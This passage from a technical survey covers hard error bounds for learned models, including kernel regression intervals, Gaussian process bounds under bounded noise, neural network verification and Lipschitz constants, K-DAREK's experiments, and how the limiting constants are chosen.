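| P(x)·√(Γ² − m) | What f can do between the readings | 0.448 |
| ε̄·Σ\|wᵢ\| | The effect of noise on a curve through the readings | 0.078 |
| \|s̃(x) − f̂(x)\| | The smoothing | 0.057 |

The model predicts 0.566 and the bound is 0.582.

The noise term can become very large when readings are close together. If there is another reading at x = 0.1, the weights for a prediction at x = 0.5 are −3.3 and 4.1, because the curve extrapolates the slope between the two readings. The noise term is then 0.74, nearly ten times its value with one reading, so an extra measurement can make this bound worse.

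Maddalena and colleagues saw this effect in their simulations. Going from 20 to 100 readings of a one-dimensional function narrowed the average interval from 1.20 to 0.73 for one model and from 1.35 to 0.74 for the other, but the intervals widened at the ends of the domain. In two dimensions, they used 625 readings of a quadratic function with noise of up to 0.5. The average bound was 2.10 when the inputs formed a grid and 3.60 when they were random. Adding 44 readings along the edges to the random ones reduced it to 2.66. Their kernel was a wider version of the one used here. A quadratic function has infinite norm under this kernel, so the assumed Γ of 196.1 was not a true limit. The two-dimensional results therefore show how wide the formula's bounds are, but the bounds were not strictly guaranteed for that function.

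### The tightest interval

In the example, the formula without the smoothing term puts the true value between 0.097 and 1.149. The upper edge is too high, since Γ = 1 rules out any value above 1. The error arises because the formula combines two different noise values. The norm term is calculated as if the reading were 0.1 too high, which makes the true value at x = 0 equal to 0.7 and leaves the function more norm to spare. The noise term is calculated as if the reading were 0.1 too low. For the lower edge, the same noise value is the worst case in both terms, so 0.097 is exactly right.

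*Robust Uncertainty Bounds in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, by Scharnhorst, Maddalena, Jiang and Jones, removes this slack by computing the edges with an optimiser. Let cᵢ be the unknown true values at the inputs of the readings, and v the unknown true value at x. The upper edge is the largest v for which |cᵢ − yᵢ| ≤ ε̄ at every reading and the smallest-norm function through all these values has norm at most Γ. The smallest such v is the lower edge. The optimiser doesn't need to search over whole functions, because if any allowed function takes these values, the smallest-norm one is also allowed. The problem is convex, so any local optimum is also global.

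The single reading gives the interval from 0.097 to 1.000. The ridge model's prediction of 0.566 has a hard error bound of 0.469 instead of 0.582. Additional readings can never widen this interval.

The authors tested both methods on a function of two inputs whose values range over about 116 units. They took 100 readings and set Γ = 1,200. The average widths were:

| Inputs | ε̄ | Tightest interval | Closed formula |
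|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 1 | 6.2 | 11.1 |
| Random | 1 | 14.6 | 64.8 |
| Grid | 5 | 20.3 | 49.2 |
| Random | 5 | 40.0 | 312.4 |

With random inputs and strong noise, the closed formula gives an interval almost three times as wide as the function's whole range. (This function also has infinite norm under the kernel they used.)

Scharnhorst and colleagues then treated the same function as an unknown constraint. They minimized an objective over settings where the function was at most −10, accepting only settings where the upper edge of the interval was below −10. The lowest objective value they found was 7.67 with 100 readings on a grid and 10.96 with 100 random readings. If the function had been known, the minimum would have been 5.69.

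The last test used a simulated chemical reactor with two concentrations that had to stay within limits. The aim was to check whether a sequence of feed rates, planned by a controller without any error bound, was safe. Separate models predicted the state at each step from one to eight steps ahead, based on 800 starting points. The boxes that contained the predicted state had an average area of 0.178 with the closed formula and 0.074 with the tightest intervals. The closed formula's box for the first step extended below the permitted concentration, so the formula could not certify the plan, but the tightest intervals did.

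### Gaussian-process formulas with a hard guarantee

Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2024), in *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise*, give a closed formula that avoids the huge weights:

|μ(x) − f(x)| ≤ σ(x)·√(Γ² − c) + ε̄·Σ|wᵢ|, with w = (K + λI)⁻¹k(x).

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian process with noise variance λ, and c is the smallest value of (y − e)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹(y − e) over all noise sequences e within the noise limit. The user may choose any positive λ. For the readings at 0 and 0.1, setting λ = 0.1 changes the weights from −3.3 and 4.1 to 0.06 and 0.72. The noise term drops from 0.74 to 0.08, while the factor in front of the square root rises from 0.25 to 0.58. With Γ = 1, the bound is at most 0.66, compared with up to 0.98 for the weights without λ.

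Reed and colleagues also tried deep kernels, which pass both inputs through a trained neural network before comparing them. They tested their bounds on simulated cars with three state variables and random noise of up to 0.1 in each output, and on simulated cars with five state variables and noise of up to 0.2. The table gives the error and the bounds, summed over the outputs and averaged over 10,000 test points, with √λ set to a fifth of the noise limit.

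| Car model | Kernel | True error | Hard bound | Bound with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 variables | standard | 0.10 | 1.96 | 1.13 |
| 3 variables | deep | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| 5 variables | standard | 0.51 | 10.33 | 5.60 |
| 5 variables | deep | 0.06 | 1.48 | 0.46 |

The hard bounds are 15 to 25 times the average error. A smaller λ doesn't always tighten the bound. For the larger car with the standard kernel, halving √λ raised the hard bound to 13.0, looser than the 11.7 from an older formula by Hashimoto and colleagues.

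The deep kernels gave much smaller bounds, but the argument for those bounds is weaker. Reed and colleagues use the same Γ as for the standard kernel and argue, without proof, that this is reasonable. If the network maps two different states to the same features, every function in the deep kernel's space has the same value at both. A true function that differs between them is not in the space, so no Γ is large enough.

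They also calculated a lower limit on the probability that a simulated pendulum stays in a safe region despite random disturbances. For a single time step, the limit was 0.923 with their hard bound, 0.499 with the older one and 0.999 with the 95% bound. Their formula adds up the risk from each step, so after ten steps the limit with the hard bound is about 0.23.

*Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise* (Lahr, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) derives the tightest interval for noise whose sum of squares has a known limit. Computing it requires a search over one number, the assumed noise variance λ. A limit ε̄ on the noise in each reading implies a limit on the sum, but the limit on the sum is weaker. With 100 readings and ε̄ = 0.1, the sum of squares is at most 1, which would also allow one reading to be off by 1.0.

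The 2026 paper by Lahr and colleagues covers limits on individual readings as well, by giving each reading its own λᵢ. The upper edge is

μ(x) + β·σ(x), with β² = Γ² + Σ ε̄²/λᵢ − yᵀ(K + Λ)⁻¹y,

where Λ is the diagonal matrix of the λᵢ, and μ and σ also use Λ as the noise variance. The formula looks like a probabilistic Gaussian-process bound with a different multiplier, but the λᵢ say nothing about the real noise. To see why the edge is valid, add up the assumptions. If ‖f‖² ≤ Γ² and every |εᵢ| ≤ ε̄, then

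‖f‖² + Σ εᵢ²/λᵢ ≤ Γ² + Σ ε̄²/λᵢ

for any positive λᵢ. The formula gives the largest f(x) under this combined limit, which admits every allowed function and possibly some others. Each choice of λᵢ therefore yields a valid edge, and the lowest of these upper edges is the edge of the tightest interval. For the single reading of 0.8 with ε̄ = 0.1, the intervals at x = 0.5 are:

| λ | μ | β | σ | Interval |
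|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.617 | 1.169 | 0.632 | −0.122 to 1.356 |
| 0.063 | 0.586 | 0.746 | 0.655 | 0.097 to 1.075 |
| 1 | 0.312 | 0.831 | 0.835 | −0.382 to 1.005 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.997 | 0.997 | −0.988 to 1.000 |

All of these intervals contain the true value. The best lower edge comes from λ = 0.063 and the best upper edge from a very large λ. Together they give the optimiser's interval, 0.097 to 1.000. The older formula by Hashimoto and colleagues always uses λ = ε̄², as in the top row.

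A program can improve the λᵢ step by step and stop at any time with a valid bound. It can also adjust them while it optimises something else, such as a robot's next command.

### The quadrotor simulation

Lahr and colleagues compared these methods on a simulated problem inspired by quadrotor drones. The unknown function maps the drone's tilt angle to the part of its acceleration, in two directions, that the standard equations miss. Wind disturbs the measurements by up to 4.0 horizontally but only 0.5 vertically, so the possible disturbances form a flat ellipse. They drew the function from the kernel's space with a norm equal to Γ, which guaranteed that it met the assumed limit on complexity.

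The looseness scale in the table runs from 0 for the tightest interval to 1 for a bound no better than one computed without data. The older methods cannot use the ellipse, so they used a noise limit of 4.0 in every direction.

| Method | Looseness, 100 readings | Solve time | Looseness, 1,000 readings | Solve time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex program with the ellipse | 0 | 0.66 s | 0 | 303 s |
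| 2026 formula, 100 improvement steps | 0.00 | 1.5 s | 0.15 | 5.1 s |
| Scharnhorst and colleagues' algorithm | 0.22 | 0.02 s | 0.19 | 2.7 s |
| Reed and colleagues' closed formula | 0.70 | 0.01 s | 0.71 | 0.05 s |

All figures are averages. At 100 readings, the cruder description of the wind accounts for 0.22 of the closed formula's looseness, since no method can do better than that with a limit of 4.0 in every direction. The remaining 0.48 comes from the formula itself. At its worst point the formula reached 2.09, so its bound there was larger than the one that follows from Γ alone. Taking the smaller of the two bounds has no downside and would have prevented this.

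At 1,000 readings, the closed formula is the only one of the four fast enough for a controller that makes ten predictions a second. The improvement steps also converged more slowly with the larger dataset. Over 95% of the best λᵢ for that dataset were infinite, so those readings had no influence on the interval's edge.

### Correlated and adversarial noise

Hard bounds tolerate such noise because their proofs cover every noise sequence within the limit, even one that an attacker picks with full knowledge of the function and the model. If the noise in a reading exceeds the limit, there may be no allowed function that fits the data. The convex program then has no solution, which reveals the problem, but an attacker whose false readings still fit some allowed function would go unnoticed.

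Hard bounds also let engineers discard data freely. A controller with 1,000 readings can use only the 100 nearest to the current input, even if it picks them after looking at their values. The interval from those 100 is still valid, though it may be wider, and the convex program in the quadrotor test would take under a second instead of five minutes. The controller can also compute intervals from several subsets and keep only their overlap. Lahr and colleagues point out that the usual probabilistic bounds don't allow this kind of selection, because they hold only for datasets that keep growing.

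As with the hard bound for the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, averaging doesn't narrow these intervals. Lahr and colleagues compared their 2025 bound with one that holds with 99% probability, using independent noise of at most 0.01. With few readings, the hard interval was much narrower. As the number of readings grew towards 1,000, it stopped improving, while the probabilistic interval kept shrinking and became the narrower one. When independence is a safe assumption, as in the simulated control task where Teutsch and colleagues test their probabilistic bounds, a bound that doesn't use it therefore wastes much of a large dataset.

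## Hard error bounds for neural networks

The worst-case intervals from a slope limit or a complexity limit work for any model, so they can give a trained neural network a hard error bound without any special theory. But the controller must store the readings and search them at every prediction. A bound derived from the network itself would be more convenient. Good software for checking trained networks exists, but most of it does not bound their prediction error.

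### What verification tools check

Here is a very small network, with one input and two neurons:

f̂(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5).

ReLU(z) is z for positive z and 0 otherwise. The output is 0 for negative x, rises with slope 1 until x = 0.5, and stays at 0.5 after that.

Verification tools such as CROWN find limits on the output over a whole range of inputs, say from −1 to 1. They enclose each ReLU between straight lines. On this range ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(x − 0.5) is at least α(x − 0.5) for any α between 0 and 1. Hence

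f̂(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 − α(x − 0.5).

With α = 0.5 the right-hand side is 0.75 for every x. The true maximum is 0.5, so this bound is valid but loose. Splitting the input range at 0 makes the bound exact. Below 0 both ReLUs are 0, and above 0 the first is exactly x, so α = 1 gives a bound of x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the program α,β-CROWN automates this. The program computes linear bounds for a box of inputs, splits the box if the bounds are inconclusive, and processes tens of thousands of the smaller boxes at once on a GPU.

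In the example, the program would certify that the output never exceeds 0.5 for x between −1 and 1. It would certify the same bound even if the true function equaled 40 there, because the calculation does not use the true function. Ataei and colleagues ran CROWN and their own error bound on the same trained network, but they leave adapting CROWN to the prediction error for future work.

A paper with "certified" in its title may not give a hard error bound either. *RS-Reg* (Miri Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2024) certifies regression models by adding normally distributed noise to the input. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the output stays within a chosen tolerance of a training example's known output 99% of the time. If the user accepts 90%, an attacker can move the input by up to 0.1 × (2.33 − 1.28) = 0.10 without pushing the probability below that level. Here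 2.33 and 1.28 are the normal quantiles for 99% and 90%. This guarantee is probabilistic and applies only around an example whose output is already known.

### The nearest-point bound

To bound the prediction error, one has to get from f(x) to f̂(x) by way of a reading (xᵢ, yᵢ). The true function changes by at most L·|x − xᵢ| between x and xᵢ. The reading differs from f(xᵢ) by at most ε̄. The gap between the reading and the network's output at xᵢ is visible in the data. Finally, the network's output changes by at most L̂·|x − xᵢ| on the way back, where L̂ is the network's own Lipschitz constant. Adding these up gives

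|f̂(x) − f(x)| ≤ |yᵢ − f̂(xᵢ)| + ε̄ + (L + L̂)·|x − xᵢ|.

Ataei and colleagues start from a version of the bound with L̂ = L. This version omits the gap between the network's output and the reading, so it holds only if the network passes through that reading.

Every data point gives a valid bound, though the nearest one is the usual choice. A slightly more distant point that the network fits well can give a tighter bound than a closer one that it fits badly, so *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (2021) takes the smallest bound over all the points.

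In the arm example, L = 8 mm per kilogram, ε̄ = 0.5 mm, and the readings are 8.0 mm at 1.0 kg and 11.0 mm at 1.5 kg. A network with L̂ = 6 mm per kilogram might output 8.2 mm at 1.0 kg, 9.6 mm at 1.25 kg and 10.9 mm at 1.5 kg. At 1.25 kg, the reading at 1.5 kg gives an error bound of 0.1 + 0.5 + 14 × 0.25 = 4.1 mm, and the other reading gives 4.2 mm. The worst-case interval from the same data runs from 8.5 to 10.5 mm, so the error of the 9.6 mm prediction is at most 1.1 mm.

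The interval is never looser than the nearest-point bound, and it doesn't need L̂. Once the controller has run the network at x, the output there is known, so the bound doesn't have to allow for how much the output might have changed. The network's constant L̂ is useful when a guarantee has to cover a whole region before the inputs are known.

*Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces vehicles' true dynamics with neural networks to prove that a disturbance, such as one car braking, does not grow as it passes down a line of vehicles. It measures the largest network error on a grid of inputs. No input is farther from a grid point than half the diagonal of a grid cell, so the error anywhere is at most the largest grid error plus (L + L̂) times half the diagonal, where L and L̂ are the Lipschitz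 constants of the true dynamics and the network. With five inputs, a grid step of 0.1 and L + L̂ = 2, this adds about 0.22. The paper takes L as known from physics.

The sum L + L̂ allows for the true function and the network changing at their maximum rates in opposite directions. If the network follows the true function well, the difference f − f̂ changes much more slowly. In *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020) use the Lipschitz constant of this difference instead. In their one-dimensional example, the constant is 0.192, the largest error at a training point is 0.116, and no input is more than 0.363 from a training point. The error is therefore at most 0.192 × 0.363 + 0.116 = 0.186. They estimate the constant statistically, so their guarantee is probabilistic.

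### The network's own Lipschitz constant

Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, adds a fixed vector and applies ReLU, which never increases the distance between two points. The layer's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most the spectral norm of W, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. The product of the layers' spectral norms is a valid Lipschitz constant for the whole network. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) calls this product the trivial bound.

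The product is loose because it assumes that every layer stretches the output of the previous layer in the worst direction. In the small network above, the weights are (1, 1) in one layer and (1, −1) in the other. Each has norm √2, so the product is 2, but the network's steepest slope is only 1. A mismatch of √2 at each of ten layers would make the product 32 times too large.

Semidefinite programming, a kind of convex optimisation over matrices, gives smaller constants. The best-known method, LipSDP from 2019, uses the fact that a ReLU's output moves in the same direction as its input and by no more. Suppose x changes by Δ and the two ReLU outputs change by v₁ and v₂. Then v₁(Δ − v₁) and v₂(Δ − v₂) cannot be negative, so adding them to the squared change of the network's output can only increase it:

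(v₁ − v₂)² ≤ (v₁ − v₂)² + 2v₁(Δ − v₁) + 2v₂(Δ − v₂) = Δ² − (v₁ + v₂ − Δ)² ≤ Δ².

The output therefore changes by at most Δ, and the exact Lipschitz constant is 1. LipSDP searches for the multipliers (here 2 for each neuron) that give the lowest bound. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) sets out the general program, and *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) confirms that its estimates are tighter than the product.

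Deeper networks need more computation because the matrix in the program grows with depth. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) reviews faster variants, including ECLipsE, which works through the network layer by layer and needs no more memory as layers are added. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computes constants that apply to a limited region of inputs and can be much smaller than the global constant. For example, the small network is flat between 0.6 and 1, so its local constant there is 0.

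One can also enforce a Lipschitz constant during training. After every training step, spectral normalisation scales down any weight matrix whose spectral norm exceeds its target. The product of the targets is then a valid L̂. Because this product can be larger than the network's true constant, the targets restrict the model more than necessary. For example, the slope of the small network above never exceeds 1, but no two-neuron network whose layers both have norm at most 1 can reproduce it. Hong and colleagues avoid this with a regression formula that has L as one of its parameters. The formula's output never changes faster than L, whatever the other parameters are, and a sparse neural network can compute it.

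### How K-DAREK passes errors between its blocks

Ataei and colleagues designed a network, K-DAREK, whose structure makes an error bound easy to calculate. In its network block, each input coordinate goes through its own small ReLU network with spectral normalisation, which outputs several numbers. Summing these outputs across coordinates gives a list of features. In its spline block, each feature goes through a curve made of cubic pieces that join at points called knots, and the prediction is the sum of the results. A clustering algorithm selects a few representative training inputs, and their features serve as the knots. An earlier version, DAREK, described in *Distance-Aware Error for Spline Networks* (2025), used splines throughout.

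For the error analysis, suppose that the true function also has two blocks, f(x) = h₂(h₁(x)), and that the model is ĥ₂(ĥ₁(x)). Inserting h₂(ĥ₁(x)) between the two gives

|f(x) − f̂(x)| ≤ |h₂(ĥ₁(x)) − ĥ₂(ĥ₁(x))| + L₂·|h₁(x) − ĥ₁(x)|,

where L₂ is the Lipschitz constant of h₂. An error in the features therefore reaches the output multiplied by L₂, and the spline block adds its own error.

The error of the spline block has two parts. The first is the error at the knots, which is known from the training data, interpolated to the current feature. The second is the error of cubic interpolation between knots. It is at most M/24 times the product of the distances to four nearby knots, where M limits how fast the third derivative of the true curve can change. Halfway between knots that are 1 apart, with M = 1, this bound is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1.5 × 1.5/24 ≈ 0.023. Halving the spacing divides the bound by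 16.

For the network block, K-DAREK adds up the distances from each input coordinate to the nearest value of that coordinate among the selected training inputs, then multiplies the total by a Lipschitz constant. It splits the true function's Lipschitz constant L evenly, giving each block √L.

A valid L isn't sufficient for the guarantee, although Ataei and colleagues present it as the condition. Suppose the true function is (x₁ − x₂)² and the four readings, all noise-free, are at (0, 0), (⅓, ⅓), (⅔, ⅔) and (1, 1), where the function is 0. A model that outputs 0 everywhere and whose features depend only on x₁ fits them perfectly. At (0, 1), each coordinate occurs in the data and the features coincide with a knot, so the formula gives a bound of 0, but the error is 1. The nearest-point bound, which uses the distance to an actual reading, gives 2.1.

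The formula fails because it assigns all the error at the knots to the spline block. This assumes that the learned features are exactly right at every knot, which nobody can check because features never appear in the data. Even under this assumption, the network block's error should include the constants of both the true and the learned features, as in the nearest-point bound, but the formula includes only one. K-DAREK's bound is therefore hard only under conditions that go well beyond a slope limit on f.

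### K-DAREK's experiments

In the most informative test, every neural model had about 200 parameters and was trained on 1,000 samples of cos(x), with x between −2π and 2π. The comparison included an exact Gaussian process, one that reduces computation by summarising the data with 13 points, two networks with an approximate Gaussian process as the last layer (DUE and SNGP), and an ensemble of three spline networks. The bound for these probabilistic methods is three standard deviations. A violation is a test point where the true value lies outside the bound.

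| Method | Mean squared error | Violations | Average bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-DAREK | 0.001 | 0% | 2.07 |
| DAREK | 0.009 | 0.1% | 4.09 |
| Exact Gaussian process | 0.002 | 36% | 0.02 |
| Gaussian process, 13 points | 0.092 | 0% | 0.23 |
| DUE | 0.036 | 0% | 1.52 |
| SNGP | 0.019 | 3.7% | 0.41 |
| Ensemble | 0.099 | 2.8% | 0.89 |

K-DAREK made the most accurate predictions, with a typical error of about 0.03, but its bound is useless. The cosine runs from −1 to 1, so a model that always outputs 0 has a hard bound of 1, half of K-DAREK's. The same data can give a much tighter bound. Since the cosine has Lipschitz constant 1, copying the output of the nearest of the 1,000 samples gives a hard bound that averages about 0.006. K-DAREK calculates its bound from only ten knots, but copying the nearest of ten evenly spaced samples would still give a bound of about 0.3. The Gaussian process's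 bound of 0.02 is too small. It is below the model's typical error, and a controller that relied on it would be wrong a third of the time.

Another experiment removed or changed parts of K-DAREK. The target was 10 cos(x), with 50 training points and nine knots unless stated otherwise.

| Variant | Mean squared error | Violations | Average bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.060 | 0% | 10.1 |
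| No spectral normalisation | 0.064 | 0% | 2,379 |
| Splines instead of the network block | 0.108 | 1.7% | 5.4 |
| 5 knots | 0.549 | 0.01% | 210 |
| 15 knots | 0.053 | 0.07% | 2.6 |

Without spectral normalisation, the predictions are about as good, but nothing limits the constant of the network block, and the bound becomes more than 200 times wider. More knots tighten the bound. At 15 knots it is narrower than the range of the target, but a few violations appear. Since these data have no noise, each violation means that a constant was too low or another assumption failed.

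Ataei and colleagues estimate the Lipschitz constants from the training data because the true values are unknown in practice. To test the effect of underestimating the constant, they added normally distributed noise to the same target and deliberately reduced the estimate. With the full estimate, the average bound was 9.0 and 1.5% of test points violated it. At half the estimate, the bound was 2.3 with 6.6% violations, and at a tenth it was 0.5 with 44.5%. Prediction accuracy hardly changed, so a test score would not have revealed that the constant was too low. They attribute the 1.5% violation rate with the full estimate to noise in the test outputs, which is plausible because normal noise is unbounded.

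On six real datasets, including concrete strength, house prices and wine ratings, the two versions of K-DAREK had no bound violations except in one case, where the rate was 0.75%. The tables for these datasets do not list the width of the bounds. The white wine model had a typical error of about 0.9 standard deviations of the ratings, which is little better than always predicting the average rating, and a bound wide enough to cover such errors is not very useful.

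Ataei and colleagues acknowledge that any bound will have no violations if it is wide enough. Zero violations in 1,000 test points are also weak evidence that the bound always holds. They show only that violations are rare, below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, and the test uses just one of the true functions that the bound has to cover.

An error bound can hold in a test even when its Lipschitz constant is too low. In one experiment, the true function was 10·exp(−x²/8), and the training data left out everything between −3 and 3. K-DAREK's bound had no violations in the gap. But the function's steepest slope is 3.0, at x = ±2, while the steepest slope outside the gap is about 2.4. A Lipschitz constant estimated from the training data must therefore be too low, and the bound held only because other parts of it were loose.

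The last experiment is a driving simulation. A car has to reach a goal among other cars whose behaviour it doesn't know, and a safety filter uses the error bound to correct its planned motion. Position, velocity and acceleration disturbances each had three strengths, giving 27 settings with 50 runs each. At the lowest acceleration disturbance, the collision rate fell from 1.8% with DAREK to 1.1% with K-DAREK. That is eight collisions against five in 450 runs per method, a difference that could easily be chance. The car got stuck in 2.8% of runs with DAREK and 3.5% with K-DAREK, and both had a success rate of 95.3%. At the two higher acceleration disturbances, the collision rate was 0.6% and 0.4% with K-DAREK, against 1.1% with DAREK at both.

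### When the true function or its equation is known

Networks often replace a slow calculation, such as a detailed simulation. In that case f is also a formula, so a verification tool can check the difference f − f̂ over a whole region.

Suppose a network approximates f(x) = x² for x between 0 and 1 by outputting x − 0.125. The tangent to f at 0.5 is x − 0.25, and on this range x² is never below this tangent and at most 0.25 above it. Therefore f(x) lies between x − 0.25 and x. The network's output is halfway between these lines, so its error is at most 0.125 at every input. This proof uses no Lipschitz constant or test points.

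*Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) presents an automatic method for proving that a network stays within a tolerance ε of a known function f throughout a region. The method divides the region into boxes, replaces f in each box with its first-order Taylor approximation plus a bound on the remainder, and has a verifier search for an input where the network's error exceeds ε. If the search finds one only because the remainder bound is too loose, the method splits the box. It certified networks with three hidden layers of 64 neurons for all ten systems tested, including a seven-dimensional spacecraft model that took 95 seconds on an ordinary processor. An older method based on a general-purpose solver finished only two of the ten within an hour.

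They also checked a network that predicts the next 50 states of a known system. Its mean squared error on validation data was 0.002, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.045. With a tolerance of 0.1, the program still found 29 inputs where the error was too large, and it certified 99.03% of the region. In the largest test, f was itself a network, with 4.2 million parameters, and the program compared it with a compressed copy of 67,000 parameters. The check took 89 hours for a tolerance of 0.6. It bounds the difference between the copy and the large network, but the large network was also learned from data, so the copy's error against the real system is still unknown.

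The same idea could work for networks that learn from measurements. The endpoints of the worst-case interval are also formulas, so a verifier could bound upper(x) − f̂(x) and f̂(x) − lower(x) over a region. This would give a hard error bound without a Lipschitz constant for the network, although the formulas would include every measurement.

Sometimes engineers know a differential equation that the target function u satisfies but not u itself. Suppose the equation is u′ = −2u + g(t) and a network û approximates u. Putting û into the equation leaves a residual, r = û′ + 2û − g. Subtracting the two equations shows that the error e = û − u obeys e′ = −2e + r. If the network starts at the correct value and |r| never exceeds 0.1, then |e| never exceeds 0.1/2 = 0.05. *Residual-Based Error Bound for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Liu, Huang and Protopapas, 2023) derives such bounds for most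 linear ordinary differential equations and some other types, with no assumption about how well the network has trained.

A small residual does not guarantee a small solution error. With u′ = +2u + g(t), errors grow instead of dying out, and a residual of 0.1 allows an error of about 20 by t = 3. *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2023) introduces ∂-CROWN, which certifies an upper bound on the residual over the whole region, but the paper studies the link to the solution error only by experiment. This certificate can be combined with a bound like that of Liu and colleagues, which needs a limit on the residual at every point, not only at sampled ones.

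*Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural KKL Observers* (2026) combines both steps for an observer, a program that estimates a system's hidden state from its sensor readings. One network maps the state into other coordinates, and a second maps it back. The error bound depends on the largest residual, the Lipschitz constant of the second network, and the largest error from mapping a state there and back. α,β-CROWN certifies all three for two textbook oscillators whose equations are known.

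These methods need access to the network's weights, but the checker in *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers* (2026) needs only the network's output, a statement of the equation and a certificate. It bounds the error of that single output, including rounding error, and works the same way for a conventional solver.

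## Where the constants come from

Calculating a hard bound requires choosing numbers that limit the unknown function and the noise. For the arm, these are L = 8 mm of sag per kilogram for the function and ε̄ = 0.5 mm for the noise. If L is too low, the bound can fail without warning, as K-DAREK's did when Ataei and colleagues understated the slope. More data does not solve the problem, because no finite dataset puts an upper limit on L.

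### A spike between two readings

For any finite dataset and any number L, some function fits the data and has a Lipschitz constant greater than L. Let g be a function that fits the data and has Lipschitz constant M, and let z be an input with no reading. Add to g a spike of height H centred on z that falls linearly to zero at a distance w. If w is smaller than the distance from z to the nearest reading, the new function agrees with g at every reading, so it fits the data equally well. Between the tip and the foot of the spike, the spike changes by H and g changes by at most M·w, so the new function has an average slope of at least H/w − M there. This slope is greater than L whenever H is greater than (L + M)·w.

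*A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) explains that the Lipschitz constant is a supremum over all inputs, so a sample that leaves some out cannot bound it from above. Measuring every input would avoid this problem, which is feasible for a machine with ten settings but not for a continuous joint angle.

Suppose the true function is y = x plus a spike 0.5 high and 0.01 wide, centred on 0.55. The engineers take noise-free readings every 0.1 from 0 to 1. All eleven lie on the line y = x, so the largest observed slope is 1. If they set L to 1, the reading at 0.5 limits the value at 0.55 to at most 0.55, and the reading at 0.6 limits it to at least 0.55. The worst-case interval there has zero width, so the error bound is 0, but the true value is 1.05 and the prediction is wrong by 0.5.

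A test set might not reveal the spike either. If the engineers checked the model at random inputs, there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that all 100 would miss the spike. The correct constant is 101, which would give a valid bound of 5.0 at x = 0.55, ten times the height of the spike.

Real machines can have similar steep stretches. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which every time step multiplies the distance from the resting point by a number a. After 100,000 steps, a distance of 1 shrinks to 0.00005 if a = 0.9999 and grows to 22,000 if a = 1.0001. An engineer who measures the final distance only for values of a up to 0.9999 sees an almost flat curve, with no sign of the steep rise just beyond.

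### Refuting a constant

Two readings can differ by at most L times their distance plus 2ε̄, so

L ≥ (|y₁ − y₂| − 2ε̄) / |x₁ − x₂|.

The arm's readings of 8.0 mm at 1.0 kg and 11.0 mm at 1.5 kg imply that L is at least (3.0 − 1.0)/0.5 = 4 mm per kilogram, but L could be 8 or even 800. The extra reading of 11.3 mm at 1.25 kg, which contradicted the arm's limits earlier, would raise the minimum to 9.2, and L = 8 would then be possible only if the tracker can be off by 0.65 mm. Data can therefore refute a pair of limits on slope and noise but never confirm it.

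Calliess's adaptive version of kinky inference uses the largest of these minimum values as its constant, L̂, and raises it whenever a new pair of readings requires a larger one. This works well for prediction, but L̂ never exceeds the true constant L as long as the noise limit is right. The worst-case guarantee that Huang quotes for Lipschitz interpolation has the form (L + L̂)·r + 2ε̄, where r is the distance to the nearest reading. This guarantee depends on L, so nobody can calculate it from the data.

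With random noise, one can calculate a lower confidence bound on L, a number that exceeds the true constant with probability at most α. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* proposes raising α so that this number overestimates L more often, but α is only an upper limit on the probability of overestimating. With α = 0.9, the number may exceed L 90% of the time or almost never.

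### Physical limits and simulators

An upper limit on these constants has to come from knowledge about the machine. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, name physical knowledge and high-fidelity simulation as sources and leave practitioners to judge each case.

For the arm, the physical quantity is stiffness. Each added kilogram pulls down with 9.81 N, so a slope of at most 8 mm per kilogram means a stiffness of at least 1.23 N per millimetre at the tool tip. A technician can test this by pushing on the tip with a force gauge. This again gives only a finite number of measurements, but the theory of how metal bends makes narrow spikes between them implausible. The technician also needs to look for play in the joints, since a joint with play has no stiffness until the slack is used up.

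If a vehicle's tyres and brakes limit its acceleration to 10 m/s² in either direction, then L = 10 m/s² for speed as a function of time. Halfway between two equal readings taken 0.1 seconds apart, the speed differs from the readings by at most 0.5 m/s plus the noise limit. The bound does not hold in a collision, which can exceed this acceleration.

If the simulator is available as a formula, engineers can calculate its constant. Suppose it computes sin 5x, whose slope changes by at most 25 per unit of x. On a grid with a spacing of 0.1, every input is within 0.05 of a grid point, so the slope anywhere is at most the largest slope on the grid plus 25 × 0.05 = 1.25. This gives a valid L of at most 6.25, against a true value of 5. In its simulations, *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* instead multiplies the largest slope on a fine grid by 1.1, which is reasonable for a smooth test function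 but gives only an estimate. Even an exact constant describes only the simulator, so the engineers still have to argue that the real arm is no steeper.

### The largest observed slope and a safety factor

Without such knowledge, people usually multiply the largest observed slope by a safety factor. Huang traces this estimator to Strongin in 1973 and finds that most later methods build on it. In the spike example, a factor of 2 widens the interval at 0.55 to [0.5, 0.6], which still excludes the true value of 1.05. A factor of 11 would have been just large enough to include it, but there is no way to tell that from the eleven readings.

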